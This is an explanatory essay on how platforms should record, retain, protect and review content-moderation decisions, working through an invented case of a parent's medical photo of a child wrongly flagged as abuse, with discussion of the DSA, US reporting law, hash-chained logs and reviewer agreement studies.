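Fidelity also depends on timing. American courts judge a government agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and they distrust reasons it supplies later. Brandes applies this principle to decision records in general and suggests flagging any record written more than 24 hours after the decision. The legal doctrine does not bind platforms, but the practical reason for it applies to them too, because readers cannot tell whether an explanation written after a complaint is honest or a rationalisation.

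### How much a form can guarantee

Brandes tested his ideas on a format he had written in June 2026 as a JSON Schema, a machine-readable specification of the fields a record must have. Validation software checks records against the schema. He wrote three synthetic records, about a disputed dataset label, the release of a picture for an advertising campaign, and a change in a register of clinical trials. He then made 164 variants of these records, each with one defect.

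| Defect | Variants | Rejected by schema validation |
|---|---|---|
| A required property deleted | 51 | 51 |
| An answer emptied | 60 | 0 |
| A field required for that subject area deleted | 23 | 0 |
| A contradiction between fields | 30 | 0 |

The overall rejection rate is meaningless, as Brandes himself says, because he chose how many defects of each type to plant. He also designed the last three types to pass validation. Three further checks caught all of them, but he had written those checks for exactly those defects. None of these results measures how often real records contain defects.

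A company should not offer its validation rate as evidence of good records, because a record can pass validation and still be useless. One counterexample is enough to show this. The designer of one record format stripped a record down as far as the schema allowed, and it still passed with no claim, rule, reason, scope or route of challenge. He also wrote a false record that turned a dissenting vote into agreement. It passed all four checks, as did a truthful record of a misapplied rule. The format's five example records, each for a different field, also passed, although they all contained the same boilerplate about how to challenge the decision.

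He then applied the ten questions to a format he had not designed, which online platforms use to send their statements of reasons to the European Commission's public database. By his grading, its 35 attributes fully cover four questions: the material, the decision-maker, the rule, and the status with its scope. They partly cover two more, what somebody asserted and what the status does not establish. The format has no place for the other four: why the matter was in doubt, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it, and how to challenge it.

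Platforms can still put such information in the free-text fields, so Brandes read 25 real statements, each from a different platform. Only two had free text that touched on any of those four questions. One described the user as "suspected" of posting prohibited content, and the other told a host to update a registration in order to offer short-term stays again. Brandes had expected the statements to do better at explaining why the content broke the rule, because the format has a field for that. But 18 of the 25 gave no such explanation in free text, or 24 under a stricter reading. The one statement that passed under both readings concerned a browser extension, which the platform had removed for requesting two permissions it did not use. The statement named both permissions, so the developer could check the claim and fix the problem.

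A mandatory field also doesn't guarantee an answer. One platform entered "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts. In another statement, the platform admitted it had copied the date of the decision into the field for the date of the content so that the upload would go through.

The sample is small, and 23 of the statements come from a single day. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, but no independent person repeated it. The stricter reading emerged only after the first 13 statements had been read, although he reports the original rule's results as the main ones. The finding that the format lacks certain fields is much more reliable than the counts, because anyone can compare the list of attributes with the ten questions.

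### What the user must receive, and what the public sees

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) sets the minimum content of a statement of reasons. The statement must give:

- the restriction and, where relevant, the territory in which it applies and its duration;
- the facts and circumstances behind the decision, including whether the provider acted on somebody's notice or on its own initiative;
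- any use of automated means, whether to find the content or to take the decision;
- the legal ground or the contractual term, with an explanation of why the content falls under it;
- clear information about redress.

The explanation must also be as specific as reasonably possible, so that the user can use the redress. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte's complaint against Facebook, *April 2025 Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA* (2025), argues that a platform therefore has to tell users which aspect of their content it objects to. This is a German campaign group's reading rather than a ruling, but it is hard to see how the parent could answer the charge without knowing this.

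A Dutch case provides an example of a vague explanation. In October 2023 Danny Mekić, a privacy expert, reposted a news item on X about criticism of the EU's plans to combat child abuse material. The item contained the words "child pornography", and shortly afterwards other users could no longer see his account, according to NL Times. He asked X for an explanation. A month later X replied that its automated systems analyse posts that may be associated with child sexual exploitation and may restrict their reach, without confirming or denying that this had happened to him, according to the DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*. X's lawyers did not confirm until January 2024 that his posts had triggered a restriction and that X had reversed it after an internal review. In July 2024 the Amsterdam district court held that X had breached Article 17 of the DSA, as well as Article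 12, which requires a contact point for users (Rechtbank Amsterdam, 2024).

X's general statement might well have been accurate, but it described the system and left out the decision. A company with good system records but no usable record of the case could say little more than that. It is unclear whether X lacked the record or chose not to share it. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal has since ruled that Mekić may see the personal data X holds on him.

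The public database contains a less complete version of each statement than the notice sent to the user. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, platforms must remove personal data, and the database omits both the moderated content and the redress options, the latter because they matter only to the addressee. Brandes examined only the public entries, so the absence of redress options from his 25 statements is not evidence that platforms fail to tell users how to complain.

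The European Commission's *API and Schema* specifies the fields. If the parent had posted the rash photograph on a social network, the platform would choose a category, here "protection of minors", and could add the keyword "child sexual abuse material". It would declare whether it detected the content automatically and whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. "Partially" covers both a reviewer who thought about the picture for ten minutes and one who clicked through without thinking. The schema allows up to 5,000 characters for the facts and 2,000 for the explanation, but has no fields for a file hash, score, threshold or model version. Its content identifier field accepts only product barcodes.

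Two fields in the schema are useful links to the internal record. Every entry needs an identifier that is unique within the platform, and the platform can derive it from its own record number so that an auditor can get from the public entry to the full record. An optional field lets a platform that relies on its terms state whether it also considers the content illegal. To fill it in, the platform would have to decide whether it means the nudity rule or the crime.

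### A full record of the rash photograph

The internal record has to hold everything that later readers may need, so a database entry is not a suitable model for it. The record below, like the case, is invented. It has separate entries for the removal, the closure, the report and the hash listing, because one may be upheld when another is reversed.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | Number 118204; decided on 14 September 2026 at 09:24 UTC, written at 09:33 |
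| Material | One image from a private album, uploaded at 08:41; cryptographic and perceptual hashes of the file |
| Assertion | Abuse classifier, version 4.2.1: score 0.93 |
| Threshold | 0.90; configuration 37, in force since 1 August 2026 |
| Why in doubt | No match on any hash list; nudity evident, purpose unknown |
| Reviewer | Staff number 3306, trained on policy version 12; opened the file at 09:21 |
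| Shown to reviewer | The image, the score and the user's country; no messages and no other pictures from the album |
| Reviewer's action | Confirmed the flag; could also have dismissed or escalated it. Reason given: "Naked child of about two. No innocent purpose visible." |
| Decision A: remove the image | Child safety policy, version 12, section 3: no images of naked children, whatever the purpose. Worldwide, no end date |
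| Decision B: close the account | Same policy, section 9: one serious breach is enough. Worldwide, no end date |
| Decision C: report to NCMEC | Apparent CSAM under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A; sent at 09:31, with NCMEC's receipt number |
| Decision D: list the hash | Company's own list, with entry number; not shared with other companies |
| Does not establish | That anyone committed a crime, that the picture had a sexual purpose, or that NCMEC or the police agree |
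| Depends on | A: the child being naked. B and C: also the absence of an innocent purpose. D: decision C |
| Re-derivation | Score: possible with the same file and classifier version 4.2.1. Reviewer's judgement: not repeatable |
| Challenge | Grounds: wrong file or account, person not a child, medical or family purpose. Routes: company's appeal form, data protection authority, courts |

Assuming its entries are true, this record is sufficient because a stranger can use it to find the error in the decision within a few minutes. The reviewer saw no innocent purpose and treated that as evidence, but the screen showed nothing that could have revealed one. The company should probably reopen the case and change what the screen shows.

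When the paediatrician's letter arrives, the company can use the recorded dependencies to see which decisions to reverse. Decisions B, C and D are no longer justified, because they all assumed that the picture had no innocent purpose. Decision A still follows from section 3, which prohibits such pictures whatever the reason. The company may want to make an exception or rewrite the rule, but it can't claim that the reviewer misapplied it.

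Some entries limit the harm that the record itself can do. The record contains hashes instead of the picture and a staff number instead of a name. The entry on what the closure does not establish stays in the record when it is shared, so readers in other organisations see it too.

The company can take its notice to the parent almost entirely from these fields:

> On 14 September 2026 we removed an image that you uploaded to your album that morning, and closed your account. Both measures apply worldwide and have no end date. Our software detected the image; nobody had complained about it. An employee looked at it and confirmed that it shows a naked child. Section 3 of our child safety policy prohibits such images whatever their purpose, and section 9 allows us to close an account after one serious breach. The employee could not see your messages or your other pictures. If the image had a medical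 or family purpose, you can send us evidence through the appeal form. You can also complain to your data protection authority or go to court.

The notice contains no score, threshold or version number. Article 17 does not require them, and the parent doesn't need them to appeal. The notice also omits the report to NCMEC, as the law often allows.

### Why the score needs its threshold and versions

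The record should include the threshold that applied at the time of the decision, because companies change their thresholds. Suppose a company raises its threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 on 1 October. In November, an auditor reviews a picture that the software flagged before the change, with a score of 0.93. If the record doesn't include the threshold, the auditor may look up the current one and wrongly conclude that the software should have let the picture through.

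The opposite mistake, missing a real fault, is worse. If the threshold in September had been 0.95, the picture's score of 0.93 should not have sent it to review. If a fault sent it there anyway and the company later lowered the threshold to 0.90, the auditor would compare 0.93 with 0.90 and see nothing wrong. In both cases she has the correct score but compares it with the wrong threshold.

The record also needs the model version, because a score is a position on the scale of the model that produced it. Neural networks can be systematically overconfident or underconfident, so a score of 0.93 does not necessarily mean a 93% chance that the picture shows abuse. After retraining, the same picture might score 0.81, and someone who tested only the new version could wrongly conclude that the original flag was a malfunction.

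A later reader may apply the wrong version of a policy. Suppose a reviewer removes a medical picture under version 12 of the child safety policy, and version 13 then adds an exception for medical pictures. An appeal reviewer who reads only the current policy will think that the first reviewer ignored the exception. She needs version 12 to judge whether her colleague made a mistake, and version 13 to decide whether the picture is allowed now.

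*Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) describes a record that stores each prediction's input identifier, model and version, probabilities, operating threshold and final result, because a reviewer has to reconstruct the policy in force as well as the score. The threshold stays outside the model, so an operator can change it without retraining, and each change therefore needs a record. The paper is a company preprint about a text classifier that answers yes, no or "to be decided". It reports the classifier's accuracy but offers only an argument that the record helps reviewers.

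In *Brain API*, Chernov (2026) compares two types of record for rules that govern computing infrastructure. One was an ordinary log of accepted and rejected requests, and the other also stored the policy versions, the circumstances at the time and the rejected alternatives. The fuller record contained the answers to all six of Chernov's audit questions, while the log contained the answers to two. He designed the fuller record and wrote the questions, and none of the decisions concerned content review, so the result mainly confirms that readers can't recover information that wasn't stored.

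The safest record stores the threshold both as a number and as a reference to the configuration it came from. The number remains available if somebody deletes the old configuration, and the reference lets an investigator see who approved the setting and whether it applied to all countries.

These fields also help the company find related errors. If it learns that version 4.2.1 gave inflated scores to pictures of skin conditions, it can list every decision by that version with a score between 0.90 and 0.95 and re-examine those first. Without the version number, it would have to reopen every decision or wait for people to complain.

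When software matches a file to a hash list, there is no classifier score, so the record needs equivalent details. The record for the grandmother's copy should name the list, the number of the matching entry, its date and the type of hash. For a perceptual match, it should also give the measured difference between the two hashes and the largest difference the software accepted. The entry number leads back to the September decision about the parent's photograph, where the error was made.

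### The same decision, badly recorded

Now suppose that the company had kept only this line:

> 14/09/2026; user 4471902; child safety violation; 0.93; reviewed: Y; account disabled; reported

The log line has a date, a user, a reason, a score and an outcome, so it would pass any check for empty fields. But it doesn't identify which of the 3,000 pictures in the parent's album led to the decision. If the parent sends in the paediatrician's letter about the rash, the company can't be sure the letter is about the right photograph.

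An auditor could not tell from a score of 0.93 alone which classifier produced it or whether it was above the threshold. "Reviewed: Y" might mean that somebody studied the picture, glanced at a thumbnail or approved a batch, and the difference could determine whether the law treats the decision as automated. "Child safety violation" might refer to the nudity rule, the seriousness rule or the crime, so the auditor could not tell which standard the reviewer applied or whether they applied it correctly.

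The damage continues outside the company. "Reported" leaves out the recipient and the receipt number, so staff who accept the parent's appeal may not know which report to withdraw. The line also omits the hash, so they would have no reason to look for it. The photograph's hash would stay on the list, and the grandmother's copy would still match it.

An engineer might recover part of this from backups, old emails and the memories of remaining staff. But she would be working after the complaint, for the company that had to answer it, and the parent could not check her account against anything written on 14 September.

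## How long to keep records, and how to protect them

A good record helps the parent only if it still exists, unaltered, when the parent appeals. The company could keep the record by never deleting anything, but it would then permanently hold an intimate picture of a child and a growing file of people it once suspected. It needs a separate deletion date for each of four things.

The content is the photograph and the rest of the album. It is the best evidence of whether the decision was right and also the most harmful thing to leak. The hash reveals very little, but every later match can lead to a decision about somebody else. The decision record matters for as long as someone can challenge the decision. The user's personal data, such as a name, email address and log-in times, lets the company contact the parent and answer the police, but nobody needs it to study the classifier's mistakes.

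### The periods in law

| Rule | What it covers | Period starts | Period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist content regulation (2021/784) | Removed terrorist content and related user data | Removal or disabling of access | After six months; later for the content if an authority or court asks because review proceedings are still running |
| US reporting law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) | The contents of a report to NCMEC, and accessible files that give context | Submission of the report | After one year at the earliest |
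| EU scanning permission (2026/1881) | Data from scanned messages in which the provider suspects abuse | Identification of the suspected abuse | As soon as the provider no longer strictly needs the data, and after 12 months at the latest |
| EU AI Act | Logs of high-risk systems | Not stated; presumably when the system writes the entry | After six months at the earliest, unless other law says otherwise |
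| GDPR | Any data that identifies a person | Collection | When the purpose no longer requires the data |

Article 6 of the European Union's terrorist content regulation requires a service to preserve only material it removed because of an official order or the special measures required once an authority has found the service exposed to terrorist content. A platform that deletes a post under its own terms, with no such order or finding, seems to have no duty to preserve it. The six-month preservation period can be extended only for appeals and court reviews. Police who need the material for longer must secure it under their national powers before the six months run out.

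American providers had to keep reported material for 90 days until May 2024, when US Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act, raised the period to a year. The statute's text, in PolicyRisk's *§2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers*, also requires them to preserve reasonably accessible files that "may provide context or additional information" about the material or the person. If the cloud company also runs the parent's email, this rule, written to help prosecutors, could also preserve the paediatrician's message that clears the parent.

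The EU's scanning permission sets a maximum retention period of 12 months rather than a minimum. It covers photos sent in messages but not those stored in an album. The European Parliament and Council of the EU let a provider store the data only to report the case, block the account, create a hash, give the user a route to redress or answer a lawful police request. The provider may create a hash only from material "reliably identified" as CSAM, a higher standard than the suspicion that justifies a report. The text doesn't specify whether the hash must also be deleted after 12 months. Deleting hashes after a year would make hash lists nearly useless, so lawmakers presumably did not intend it.

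The American minimum and the European maximum are both one year, but the European year starts when a reviewer identifies a picture in a message and the American year starts when the company reports it. A gap of a few minutes is unlikely to lead to litigation, but if a company takes three weeks to report, EU law will require deletion three weeks before American law allows it. The Regulation's preamble leaves preservation duties under "Union or national law" untouched, but that probably means the law of EU countries rather than American law, so prompt reporting is the easiest way to limit the conflict. The preamble also counts from "detection" where the article says "identification", so a cautious provider would start the European year when the software flags the picture.

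The 12-month limit has no extension for a pending complaint, unlike the terrorist content rule. A user who sues in the eleventh month may need a court order to stop the provider from deleting the evidence.

Providers of high-risk AI systems must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*). Deployers have a matching duty under Article 26 (SpringLex, 2024). These rules will apply to some police software from December 2027, but not to the cloud company's classifier.

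Standards bodies have been drafting more detailed rules for such logs. The international project, ISO/IEC 24970, concerns logging by AI systems in general, while European standards bodies have been working on standards to support the AI Act. A provider that follows one of these European standards is presumed to comply with the Act, but only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. No standard can extend the Act to systems outside its scope.

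The GDPR doesn't set a fixed retention period. The company has to name a purpose for each item, work out when that purpose ends and delete the item then. The regulation also lets a person who needs their data for a legal claim, including the parent, require the company to keep it even when the company no longer needs it.

### Checking a decision when almost nobody may see the file

An auditor normally checks a decision by looking at the same material, but here the American statute requires the company to keep the material in a secure location and limit staff access to what preservation requires. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the related liability rules, a provider must also permanently destroy the images if a law enforcement agency asks.

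The company can still make the decision checkable by having one person ask the questions and another open the file. The auditor, who sees only the record, writes down her questions, such as whether the picture shows an adult, a sexual act or signs of a medical purpose. One of the few authorised employees, preferably someone who did not take part in the decision, opens the sealed copy. He first computes its cryptographic hash and compares it with the one in the record, to confirm that it is the right picture. He then answers the questions in writing, without having seen the original reviewer's reasons, and the auditor compares his answers with the reviewer's account.

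This works only while somebody lawfully holds a copy. Before the company destroys its copy, an authorised employee should therefore write a factual description, such as: "child of about two, unclothed from the waist down, rash visible, no other person, no sexual act". A later reader would learn much less from the original reviewer's "no innocent purpose visible", which is a conclusion. If NCMEC or the police still have the file, they can compare its hash with the one in the record and check the description for the company. Once every copy is gone, nobody can check the description, and an auditor should treat it as testimony.

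### A schedule for the rash photograph

The company took its decisions and sent its report on 14 September 2026. With no appeal and no police request, it could use these dates:

| Item | Keep until | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed copy of the photograph | 14 September 2027 | American preservation period |
| Rest of the album, locked | 14 September 2027 | May provide context; allows restoration |
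| Log-in times, IP addresses, payment details | 14 September 2027 | Needed only for the report and police requests |
| Decision record with account number, plus one contact address | 31 December 2029 | Ordinary German limitation period for claims |
| Decision record without any link to the user | Removal of the hash from the list | Explains later matches |
| Hash | Withdrawal of the finding | Recognises further copies |

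No law prescribes the 2029 date. Claims under German law ordinarily expire three years after the end of the year in which the person learned of them, and until then the company may have to defend its decision in court. A regulator could consider this too long to keep a record of a child abuse accusation, which is a good reason to restrict access to the record after the first year.

The company has to keep the stripped record for as long as it keeps the hash. If it deleted all trace of the September decision in 2029 but kept the hash, a match in 2035 would lead to an entry that nobody could explain or correct.

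Suppose the parent appeals late, enclosing the paediatrician's letter, on 20 August 2027, 25 days before the company's default deletion date. The company should immediately stop the automatic deletion of the album and the personal data, since it now needs them for the appeal. Keeping the photograph is harder to justify. American law allows a provider to keep reported material beyond the year, but only to reduce or prevent online child sexual exploitation, and clearing an innocent parent does not obviously fit that purpose. If the picture is lawful, the company can keep it and put it back, but the appeal has to settle whether it is lawful. The safest course is to have an authorised reviewer examine the sealed copy within the 25 days.

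If someone appealed in 2028, the company could no longer return the photograph. But it could still use the dependencies in the record to reopen the account and remove the hash, without seeing the photograph again.

A police request changes the retention schedule for only some items. For example, German investigators might serve an order on 1 June 2027 requiring the company to preserve the photograph and the log-in records until 1 December. According to GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, an EU directive on electronic evidence requires services operating in the EU to appoint a representative who receives such orders, but the wider package will cover only providers established in the EU until the EU and the United States reach an agreement. An order to a company without an EU establishment may have to go through American authorities, which takes time, so investigators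 need to know when the company plans to delete the material.

The company suspends deletion of the two items in the order, records who asked and on what legal basis, and leaves all other deletion dates unchanged. The photograph will now be kept eleven weeks longer than the album and the messages. Such a narrow order preserves the basis of the accusation but not the material that could explain it. The company should tell the investigators this before September. It should also give the parent the deletion dates in the original notice, because it may be unable to mention the order later.

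### A log that reveals changes

Staff can legitimately delete records on schedule, but not quietly edit them after a complaint. An append-only log lets staff add entries but not change or remove old ones. Access rules alone do not guarantee this, since an administrator can usually get around them. A hash chain makes changes detectable by including in each entry the hash of the previous one.

Real systems use a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 over the entire text of an entry. To keep the arithmetic easy to follow, this example multiplies the previous entry's hash by 3, adds the time of the event written as a number, and keeps the last two digits. The first entry has no predecessor, so its previous hash is 00.

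| Entry | Event | Previous hash | Calculation | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:21, reviewer opens the file | 00 | 0 + 921 = 921 | 21 |
| 2 | 09:24, reviewer confirms the flag | 21 | 63 + 924 = 987 | 87 |
| 3 | 09:31, company reports to NCMEC | 87 | 261 + 931 = 1192 | 92 |

After the parent complains, somebody changes 09:21 to 09:11 so that a three-minute review appears to have taken thirteen minutes. Anyone can now recompute the hash of entry 1 and get 11, because 911 ends in 11. Entry 2 still contains 21, so the check fails at entry 1.

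The forger could replace the 21 in entry 2 with 11, but this changes the hash of entry 2 to 57, and entry 3 still contains 87. If the forger also replaces the 87 with 57, the hash of entry 3 becomes 02, all three entries are consistent, and the check passes. The chain therefore protects an entry only against a forger who can't rewrite everything after it. The newest entry has no protection, because no other entry contains its hash yet. Someone could also delete entries from the end without causing a mismatch.

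The company can close most of this gap by sending the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour. The forged log ends in 02, which doesn't match the 92 the auditor has on file. The auditor learns nothing about the parent or the photograph from the hash. This arrangement does not protect entries that somebody changes before the hourly deposit, and it fails if the auditor lets the company replace old hashes.

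The company can keep a permanent chain and still meet its duty to delete personal data by keeping that data out of the log. If entry 1 contained a name, removing it would break the check. Each log entry instead holds only a record number and a hash of the decision record, while the record itself is stored in an ordinary database with a deletion date. The company adds a random number to the record before hashing it, so that nobody can guess a name and test it against the log. After the company deletes the record and its random number, the chain is still intact and nobody can trace the remaining hash to a person.

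### Unaltered is not the same as complete or true

A chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since they joined it, but not that every event was logged. If the review tool never logged that a reviewer had opened the file, the chain has no gap where that event should be. Brandes relies here on Zhao and colleagues, who found in their work on claims about AI agents that a record written only by the audited party cannot establish that nothing is missing.

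Depositing hashes with an outsider doesn't reveal events missing from the log, because the outsider receives hashes only of what the company chose to log. An outsider with its own records of the events can find some of these gaps. NCMEC issues a receipt for each report, so an auditor can compare its count for a week with the company's. If NCMEC has 5,000 receipts and the log has 4,998 reports, two entries are missing. Users have the notices sent when their accounts were closed, and a classifier supplier that charges per image has a count of the images it scored. Flags that a reviewer dismissed are the hardest to count from outside because they lead to no report or notice, but an auditor needs them to judge how careful the reviewers were.

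A hash chain preserves a false entry, such as "examined individually" for an item that nobody examined individually, just as it would a true one. A company that advertises a "tamper-proof" record is therefore not promising that the record is accurate.

### Who may read and correct the record

A database of these records is in effect a list of people accused of child abuse. Many of them will be guilty, but the list will also include innocent people like the parent. On the hypothetical platform with 100 million uploads, it would contain about 100 wrongly confirmed flags and at most 950 correct ones, so even at best nearly one entry in ten would be wrong. An employee who finds a neighbour's name there cannot tell whether the entry is correct.

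People should have access only to the records their task requires. A reviewer needs the cases assigned to them, and an appeal handler needs the full record of the case under appeal. Engineers who study errors need scores, thresholds and versions, but not account numbers. Only a few people should be able to search by name, because a name search lets them use the case files as a blacklist. The table that links account numbers to people belongs in a separate system, so that a leak of the records alone does not reveal who holds the accounts.

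Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues (2026), in *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations*, describe a stricter way to enforce such limits, designed for AI agents in the security teams of financial firms. Every task starts with a permission object that lists the user's role, the data and tools within reach, and an expiry time. Each component checks this object before releasing anything and refuses if it is missing. A component can narrow the permissions it passes on but never widen them. The system logs every refusal and the rule the request broke. Where feasible, reports contain references to sensitive evidence instead of copies, which would suit the rash photograph. The design is a proposal with an evaluation plan, and Fatouros and colleagues do not claim to have validated it in production. By their own account, the permission object stops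 only requests that go beyond a user's permissions, so it would not stop a reviewer from opening an assigned case and then gossiping about it.

Logging reads is the main defence against that kind of misuse. Each read should add an entry to a chained log that the readers cannot edit, recording the reader, the record, the time and the case that justified the read. Somebody outside the review team then has to check the entries for suspicious patterns, such as staff opening closed cases or records from their own town. The read log needs its own short deletion period and tightly restricted access, because it shows which employees looked at which suspects.

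Staff should correct a record by adding a new entry, never by overwriting the original. If a reviewer entered the wrong policy version, for example, an authorised colleague should add an entry that identifies the mistake, gives the right version and refers to the original. The system should show the corrected entry first, so that a hurried reader does not take the old one as current. Reviewers should not approve corrections to their own cases, because they have the most to gain from making the record look better.

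American law also restricts disclosure outside the company. A provider may disclose the contents of a report only to law enforcement agencies and NCMEC, or as necessary to respond to legal process. This probably prevents the company from warning the parent's next provider. Independent auditors are not on the list of permitted recipients, so a company that wants an outside check of its NCMEC reports may have to answer the auditor's questions about the files without sharing the files.

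The REPORT Act requires contractors that NCMEC hires to handle images to minimize the number of employees with access, encrypt the images in storage and in transfer, undergo an independent security audit every year and promptly fix any problems it finds. Platforms must preserve reported material in line with the cybersecurity framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but the Act does not require them to undergo the yearly audit. A platform that holds the same kind of images has little reason to protect them less strictly than these contractors do.

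## How reviewers check and overrule a classification

In the invented record, an employee opened the rash photograph, saw a score of 0.93 beside it and confirmed the flag three minutes later. The company had chosen to have a person check every new file, to use only one reviewer, and to show that reviewer the score. It could have made each of these choices differently. A company that uses several reviewers must also decide what happens when they disagree and whose answer counts.

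Nearly all the benefit of adding a second reviewer depends on her independence from the first. On the hypothetical platform with 100 million uploads, reviewers who catch 99% of the wrong flags still wrongly confirm the flags on 100 harmless files. If a second, equally good reviewer checks every confirmed flag and her mistakes are independent of the first reviewer's, about one harmless file stays flagged. If she copies his decision half the time, about 50 do.

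If the company acts only when all reviewers agree, adding reviewers also makes it miss more real abuse. If each reviewer recognises 95% of the 950 prohibited files, one reviewer confirms about 902 and two agree on about 857. The company can avoid most of this loss by sending disagreements to a third person. But adding reviewers does not make up for missing information. Two people who see the rash photograph without the paediatrician's message will probably make the same mistake.

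### Which files a person looks at

A company can save work by having people review only the files the software is unsure about. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 AI-written sentences that raters had to classify as accurate or inaccurate. The software alone was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the software was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the software 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

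That is a real gain, but these figures also imply that the software was wrong on about 125 of the 1,638 sentences that no person would have seen. An error rate of nearly 8% may be tolerable for rating sentences, but it would be indefensible for closing accounts and reporting people to the police. The rash photograph is the kind of file that would skip human review, because its score was high.

It is safer to choose which files a person reviews by the consequences of the decision. A person should look at any newly flagged file before the company closes an account, sends a report or adds a hash to a list. EU law already requires this before a report for new material in private messages. The company can act on exact copies of a file that people have properly reviewed without another review, which also spares reviewers from seeing the material again.

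### Five organisations, five procedures

Specialist organisations do not agree on how many reviews are enough. In early 2025, Rottier and colleagues interviewed 14 experts from seven organisations, including police forces, hotlines and the industry consortium against terrorist content. Five of the seven manage hash databases, and no two of them worked the same way. The researchers call these five A to E to protect their procedures.

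| | Reviews per file | Sight of earlier votes | What it lists | Hashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Three | Number of votes, not their content | Child pornography, animal pornography | 2–10 million |
| B | No fixed procedure; members add hashes themselves | Not specified | Content that meets shared criteria | 2–10 million |
| C | Three | Number of votes; classed as non-blind | Severe abuse of real children under 13 | Under 500,000 |
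| D | One, two, three or more, depending on the case | Varies | Three categories, with up to 21 tags per image | 2–10 million |
| E | Two, formerly three | Yes | CSAM and material harmful to children | Over 10 million |

Rottier and colleagues use the term "blind" loosely. They class A as blind and C as non-blind, although reviewers at both see how many votes a file has received. One possible reason is that C gives the last reviewer a separate screen for the deciding vote. If only approved files reach that screen, she can tell from seeing it how her colleagues voted.

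The organisations also handle uncertain cases differently. D requires several assessments for ambiguous material, especially where the child might be 14 or older. E moves images of young children to the front of the queue for a second reviewer. At A, a disputed file stays in a provisional queue, where it may receive more votes, and enters the database once it has three positive votes.

A's rule could be weaker than it sounds if the number of votes is unlimited. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of calling a borderline picture abuse, the chance that three in a row do so is under 3%, but the chance that at least three out of ten do so is 62%. A rule of this kind should therefore fix the number of votes in advance or let negative votes count against listing.

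### What the Dutch police experiment measured

Rottier and colleagues were able to test whether reviewers should see each other's votes. In May 2025, two Dutch police experts whose daily work is classifying suspected CSAM reviewed 2,031 images and videos that a police colleague had already classified. They sorted each into CSAM, animal pornography or "other". They could not see any earlier votes for the first 1,000 items, then opened a tab that showed them for the remaining 1,031. The police system groups near-identical files for review but lists them separately afterwards, so the results cover more files than the experts reviewed.

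| | Votes hidden | Votes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Files in the results | 1,140 | 1,373 |
| Agreement | 89.4% | 97.1% |
| Kappa, all files | 0.670 | 0.893 |
| Kappa, images | 0.601 | 0.893 |
| Kappa, videos | 0.812 | 0.829 |

Raw agreement flatters reviewers when most files fall into one category. Two people who each put 80% of files into "other" at random would still agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *o* is the observed agreement and *e* the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer uses each category, then

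kappa = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*).

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Rearranging the kappa formula gives the chance agreement, *e* = (*o* − kappa) / (1 − kappa), where *o* is the observed agreement. For the published figures, this is (0.894 − 0.670) / 0.330, or about 68%, with votes hidden and (0.971 − 0.893) / 0.107, or about 73%, with votes visible. Observed agreement therefore exceeded chance by about 21 of a possible 32 percentage points with votes hidden, and by about 24 of a possible 27 with votes visible.

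The experiment cannot show that visible votes make reviewers more accurate, because it had no independent answer key. A file's "true" category was whatever three reviewers agreed on, so a second reviewer who copied a mistake would raise agreement without improving accuracy. One of the experts reported looking at the others' answers in some doubtful cases. The results for images and videos also suggest copying. Seeing the votes hardly changed agreement on videos, which offer more cues, but sharply raised agreement on the more ambiguous images.

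The two phases used different files, however, so the second set may simply have been easier. The experts also sometimes disagreed with earlier votes. With those votes visible, all three reviewers agreed on 1,257 of the 1,373 files, which leaves 116 files, or 8.4%, on which at least one dissented. The paper reports 126 files but the same percentage, so 126 is probably a misprint. The two added reviewers seem to have disagreed with each other on only about 3% of files. On another 5% or so, they apparently agreed with each other and rejected the first vote.

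The 8% shows that a third opinion turns up disputed files even among experts who use the same three categories under the same national law. Rottier and colleagues go on to discuss the figure as if it were a rate of false positives, which is wrong because a lone dissenter may have spotted abuse that two colleagues missed, or may have clicked the wrong button. The comparison was possible only with votes visible, and a blind third reviewer might well have dissented more often.

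### Why the experts disagreed

Afterwards both experts discussed 49 disputed items with the researchers. The most common explanation was that only one of them had recognised a known series. Under Dutch case law, a picture that looks innocent on its own can count as CSAM if it belongs to a set that includes explicit abuse, so a reviewer who recognises the series from the room or a logo will classify the picture differently from one who doesn't. Rottier and colleagues suspect this matters less in ordinary police work, where reviewers usually see a whole collection.

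Age came up almost as often. The experts judged it by skin, teeth and body proportions, and found this harder with poor images and with children of other ethnic backgrounds. When unsure, they tended to choose "other", but some became unsure sooner than others. They also differed over pose and framing. One pointed out that a picture might show a girl at a nudist campsite, and that a parent's playful photo need not be sexual. Captions were also difficult, because a sexual caption can change the meaning of a neutral picture, but the experts weren't certain that text alone was enough in law.

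These disputes need different remedies. Disagreements about series come from missing information, so the review tool should display related files. When a person could be 16 or 19, better screens help little, and it may be impossible to tell. Disagreements about pose usually mean the rule is too vague, and more votes will only show what most reviewers think it should say.

### When the earlier vote comes from software

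A classifier's flag also acts like an earlier vote, and it is the one that a platform's reviewers nearly always see. If colleagues' votes influence reviewers to agree, a classifier score of 0.93 may do the same. This is an inference, because the Dutch experiment involved no classifier. The influence could be weaker than that of colleagues, since one of the experts trusted familiar colleagues more than new ones, or stronger if reviewers believe that the software is usually right.

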